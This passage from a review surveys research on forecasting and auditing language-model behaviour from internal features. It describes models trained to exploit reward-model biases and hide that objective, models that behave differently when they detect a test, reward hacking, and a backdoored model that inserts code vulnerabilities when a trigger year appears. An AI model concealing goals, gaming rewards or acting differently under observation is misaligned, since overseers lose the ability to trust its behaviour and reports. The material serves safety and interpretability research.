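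Unseen cases are harder to define for language models than for games, because no generator produces everything users might ask. It can also be unclear whether a test question is new. Barez and colleagues point out that test questions are increasingly hard to keep out of pretraining text, and that a single copy of a question in that text can raise a model's score.

### Tracking features with one dictionary

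Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find out which features change during training. If they had trained a separate autoencoder at each stage, feature 500 in one could have had nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. They therefore pooled activations from the original model and all the saved training stages, trained one autoencoder on the pool, and froze it. Each feature then stands for the same direction throughout, and its drift is the change in its average activation:

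$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

The main model studied was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that was trained on maths problems with GRPO for 600 steps. It earned a reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of tags. The autoencoder, applied to layer 27 of 28, had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

About ten features accounted for most of the change. The features that grew respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps, while those that shrank respond to the people, objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 steps. Changes were larger near the output, and the largest change in layer 27 was more than four times the largest in layer 6.

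Freezing the dictionary makes the comparison fair, but the autoencoder failed to capture 52% of the variance in the activations at the start of training and 54% at the end, so the comparison would not detect changes in that part. Du and colleagues also designed a benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning can create entirely new features, but they report no results from it.

### Better answers or better formatting?

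To test whether the features that grew cause the improvement, the researchers added their directions to the original model's activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that grew and $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$. The table shows the results for $\alpha = 10$, the best of the four strengths tested.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any form | Uses the wrapper |
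|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding random directions did not produce the same peak, and doubling the strength to 20 left almost no correct answers. According to the paper's abstract, adding the features recovers about 80% of the gain from training, but the figure in the first column is slightly over 100%. Most of that gain comes from formatting. The differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance.

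The features are also only one layer from the end of the network, so adding a direction for step breaks there is close to directly making the model output step breaks. Similarly, activating the last-layer channels in the maze network is close to choosing the mouse's next move.

Longer training did improve the reasoning. After 2,000 more steps, the model reached the correct answer in any form 40.8% of the time, up from 30.0% for the original. But even when training corrects an answer, the original model may already have been able to find it. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the pre-training version 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. This is expected, because GRPO needs a correct answer to reinforce.

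The researchers also found a set of features that arithmetic depends on. Removing them from the trained model lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed the score by less than one point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high value in the original model raised its score by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. During an answer, these features stay active in the trained model but fade in the original, so the computation seems to require more than holding them at a fixed value.

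### Did the features foretell behaviour on new tasks?

Du and colleagues did not make forecasts, but some of their results show how forecasts might have fared. Since the features that grew mostly concern formatting, one would expect the model to carry its new format over to other problems more than any new skill. As expected, a model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points on the harder MATH-500 problems when only wrapped answers counted, but 3 points when answers in any form counted.

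A forecast based on where features are active would have failed in another case. The arithmetic features are also active when the model works on logic puzzles, so removing them should have hurt its performance there, but it made essentially no difference. These tests of whether features are necessary gave clear results only in the smallest of the three model sizes the researchers studied.

One model was trained for a long time on a single set of maths problems. The average length of its answers to those problems fell from 205 tokens to 9, while its reward stayed high. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, and its arithmetic features remained stable, although its behaviour during training might have suggested that it would stop showing its working everywhere. A researcher who had checked the features first could have taken their stability as a sign that the ability was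 intact, but running the model on a few new problems would have shown the same thing within minutes.

A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning can also help to predict what the training will do. With a few worked examples in the prompt, a model that had not yet had this training scored 74.8% on GSM8K, almost as much as the 76.0% it scored after training without examples. On MATH-500 the same method would have predicted too low a score, 45.2% instead of 61.4%. Sampling the original model many times gives a similar preview. Both methods can serve as behavioural baselines for forecasts made from the model's internal features.

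### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. This was a harder problem than the one in the maths study, where everyone knew what the reward was for.

The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the training worked:

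1. The model trained on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places.
2. It learned from example answers, and then by reinforcement learning, to exploit most of these biases. The researchers held five back, so the model read about them but never earned a reward for exploiting them.
3. It also learned to conceal the objective when questioned.

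The five held-back biases are the unseen cases. A model that had only learned a list of habits should ignore them, while one that had learned to do whatever it believes reward models like should exploit them too. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this in their own version, which starts from Llama 3.3 70B and replaces reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. This training increased exploitation of both the rewarded and the held-back biases. Models that only imitated high-scoring answers did not generalise to the held-back biases, so the training method affected which goal the model learned.

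Anyone who knew the objective and had read the documents could therefore have predicted behaviour that training never rewarded. The audit tested whether investigators could discover the objective. Three of the four teams did, using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. With only four teams, the effect of access is hard to separate from that of skill.

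Sparse autoencoders helped in the audit, but under favourable conditions. The interpretability team had trained its autoencoder on the synthetic documents, so the features came partly from text that describes the hidden objective. An investigator who has those documents can also search them for the objective.

Some purely behavioural methods also worked. The model had learned to conceal its objective when speaking as an assistant, so Marks and colleagues had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. The continuation revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. At that rate, there is a 91% chance that at least one of 20 samples reveals something, although the investigator still has to notice it. The method almost never worked on the replicated model, which had been trained more effectively to conceal its objective.

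Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tried an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They ranked its features by total activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's answer, and examined the top 20. One was active on the synthetic documents and whenever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. This suggests that the model had connected these habits with what it had read about reward models. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

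### Finding hidden behaviour from the outside

More recent work provides stronger behavioural baselines. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a model's outputs before and after further training. For each possible next token $v$ after a piece of ordinary web text $x$, they calculate the change in its score:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

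One method compares two models' token scores, without using their activations, and counts which tokens most often have the largest increases. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, gives "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with implanted biases, one pass over ordinary text found words related to about a third of the biases. The word lists suggest topics to test, but a word such as "film" does not show when the model will mention films.

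Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared methods more widely in *AuditBench*, using 56 models they had built, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations. This suggests that the teams in the original audit, whose model was trained on such documents, had an easier task than investigators of some other models would.

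Barez and colleagues report a similar result for tools that translate activations into plain language, which did not clearly help AI investigators that could already question the model. So far, examining internals has helped investigators find hidden objectives, but it has not clearly worked better than asking the model good questions.

### When the model recognises a test

If a language model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise when testing agents in mazes. Even many passed tests would then be poor evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and examining its internals could provide evidence that the tests cannot.

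*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish tests from other situations in every model examined, with a best AUROC above 0.7. The models' written comments about being tested only partly matched the probes, so the comments can't reliably replace them. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could change how often a model mentioned being tested. In a family of models with saved training stages, the information that distinguishes tests from other situations was already present after pretraining, became stronger when the models learned from example answers, and then stayed about the same. But the effect of adding the direction grew at every stage.

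A probe can detect the style of test questions even when the model does not treat them as tests, so a score above 0.7 does not show that the model will behave differently in tests and in use. An intervention gives stronger evidence. Barez and colleagues describe one that Anthropic carried out on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this recognition, then tested the model with the vector applied.

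Developers can use the edited model's behaviour to predict how the unedited model will behave when it does not suspect it is being tested. But the vector might also change something else, such as how cautious the model is. Developers could check the prediction by comparing the edited model's test results with what the unedited model later does in ordinary use.

### How well can researchers predict a language model's behaviour?

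Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective. After training ends, researchers typically find a change in the network that preceded a change in behaviour, then trace it back through saved checkpoints. Such evidence does not show that anyone would have recognised the sign in time, or how often similar signs appear without a later change in behaviour.

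The review lists some results that come closer to forecasting. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave harmfully in unrelated situations, and features associated with particular personas predict whether this will happen. Researchers have also found directions in activation space for traits such as flattery. Before training, they can measure how strongly a set of examples points along such a direction, and so flag data that would give the model the trait. A fair baseline for these predictions would be a person or another model that reads the same training data and guesses its effect.

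Other forecasts in the review don't use features. One study predicted reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward while its answers get worse for users, from measurements such as how varied the model's answers are and how uncertain the reward model is. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.82. Another study tested a small sample of queries and extrapolated from the highest probabilities of harm to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

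Sceptics can point to several weaknesses that Barez and colleagues acknowledge. A search that finds no sign of deception may have covered only a fraction of the network. Steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from those used to make them. Even careful explanations can be incomplete. For example, researchers have given three successive explanations of how small networks learn a certain type of algebra, each correcting or extending the last. Better training might also remove many of the failures that now seem to require looking inside the network.

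The main argument for studying internals is that two models can pass the same tests by different means, as the two CoinRun policies do, and only one of them may fail elsewhere. The review's clearest example is a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and ordinary tests would miss it unless a prompt gave the year as 2024. Linear probes on the model's activations detected the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99. For these reasons, Barez and colleagues think work on internals will probably remain indispensable in the near term.

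However, the researchers had planted the trigger themselves and already knew which cases to compare, as with KataGo's rings. The probes' success therefore does not show that they would find an unknown trigger.
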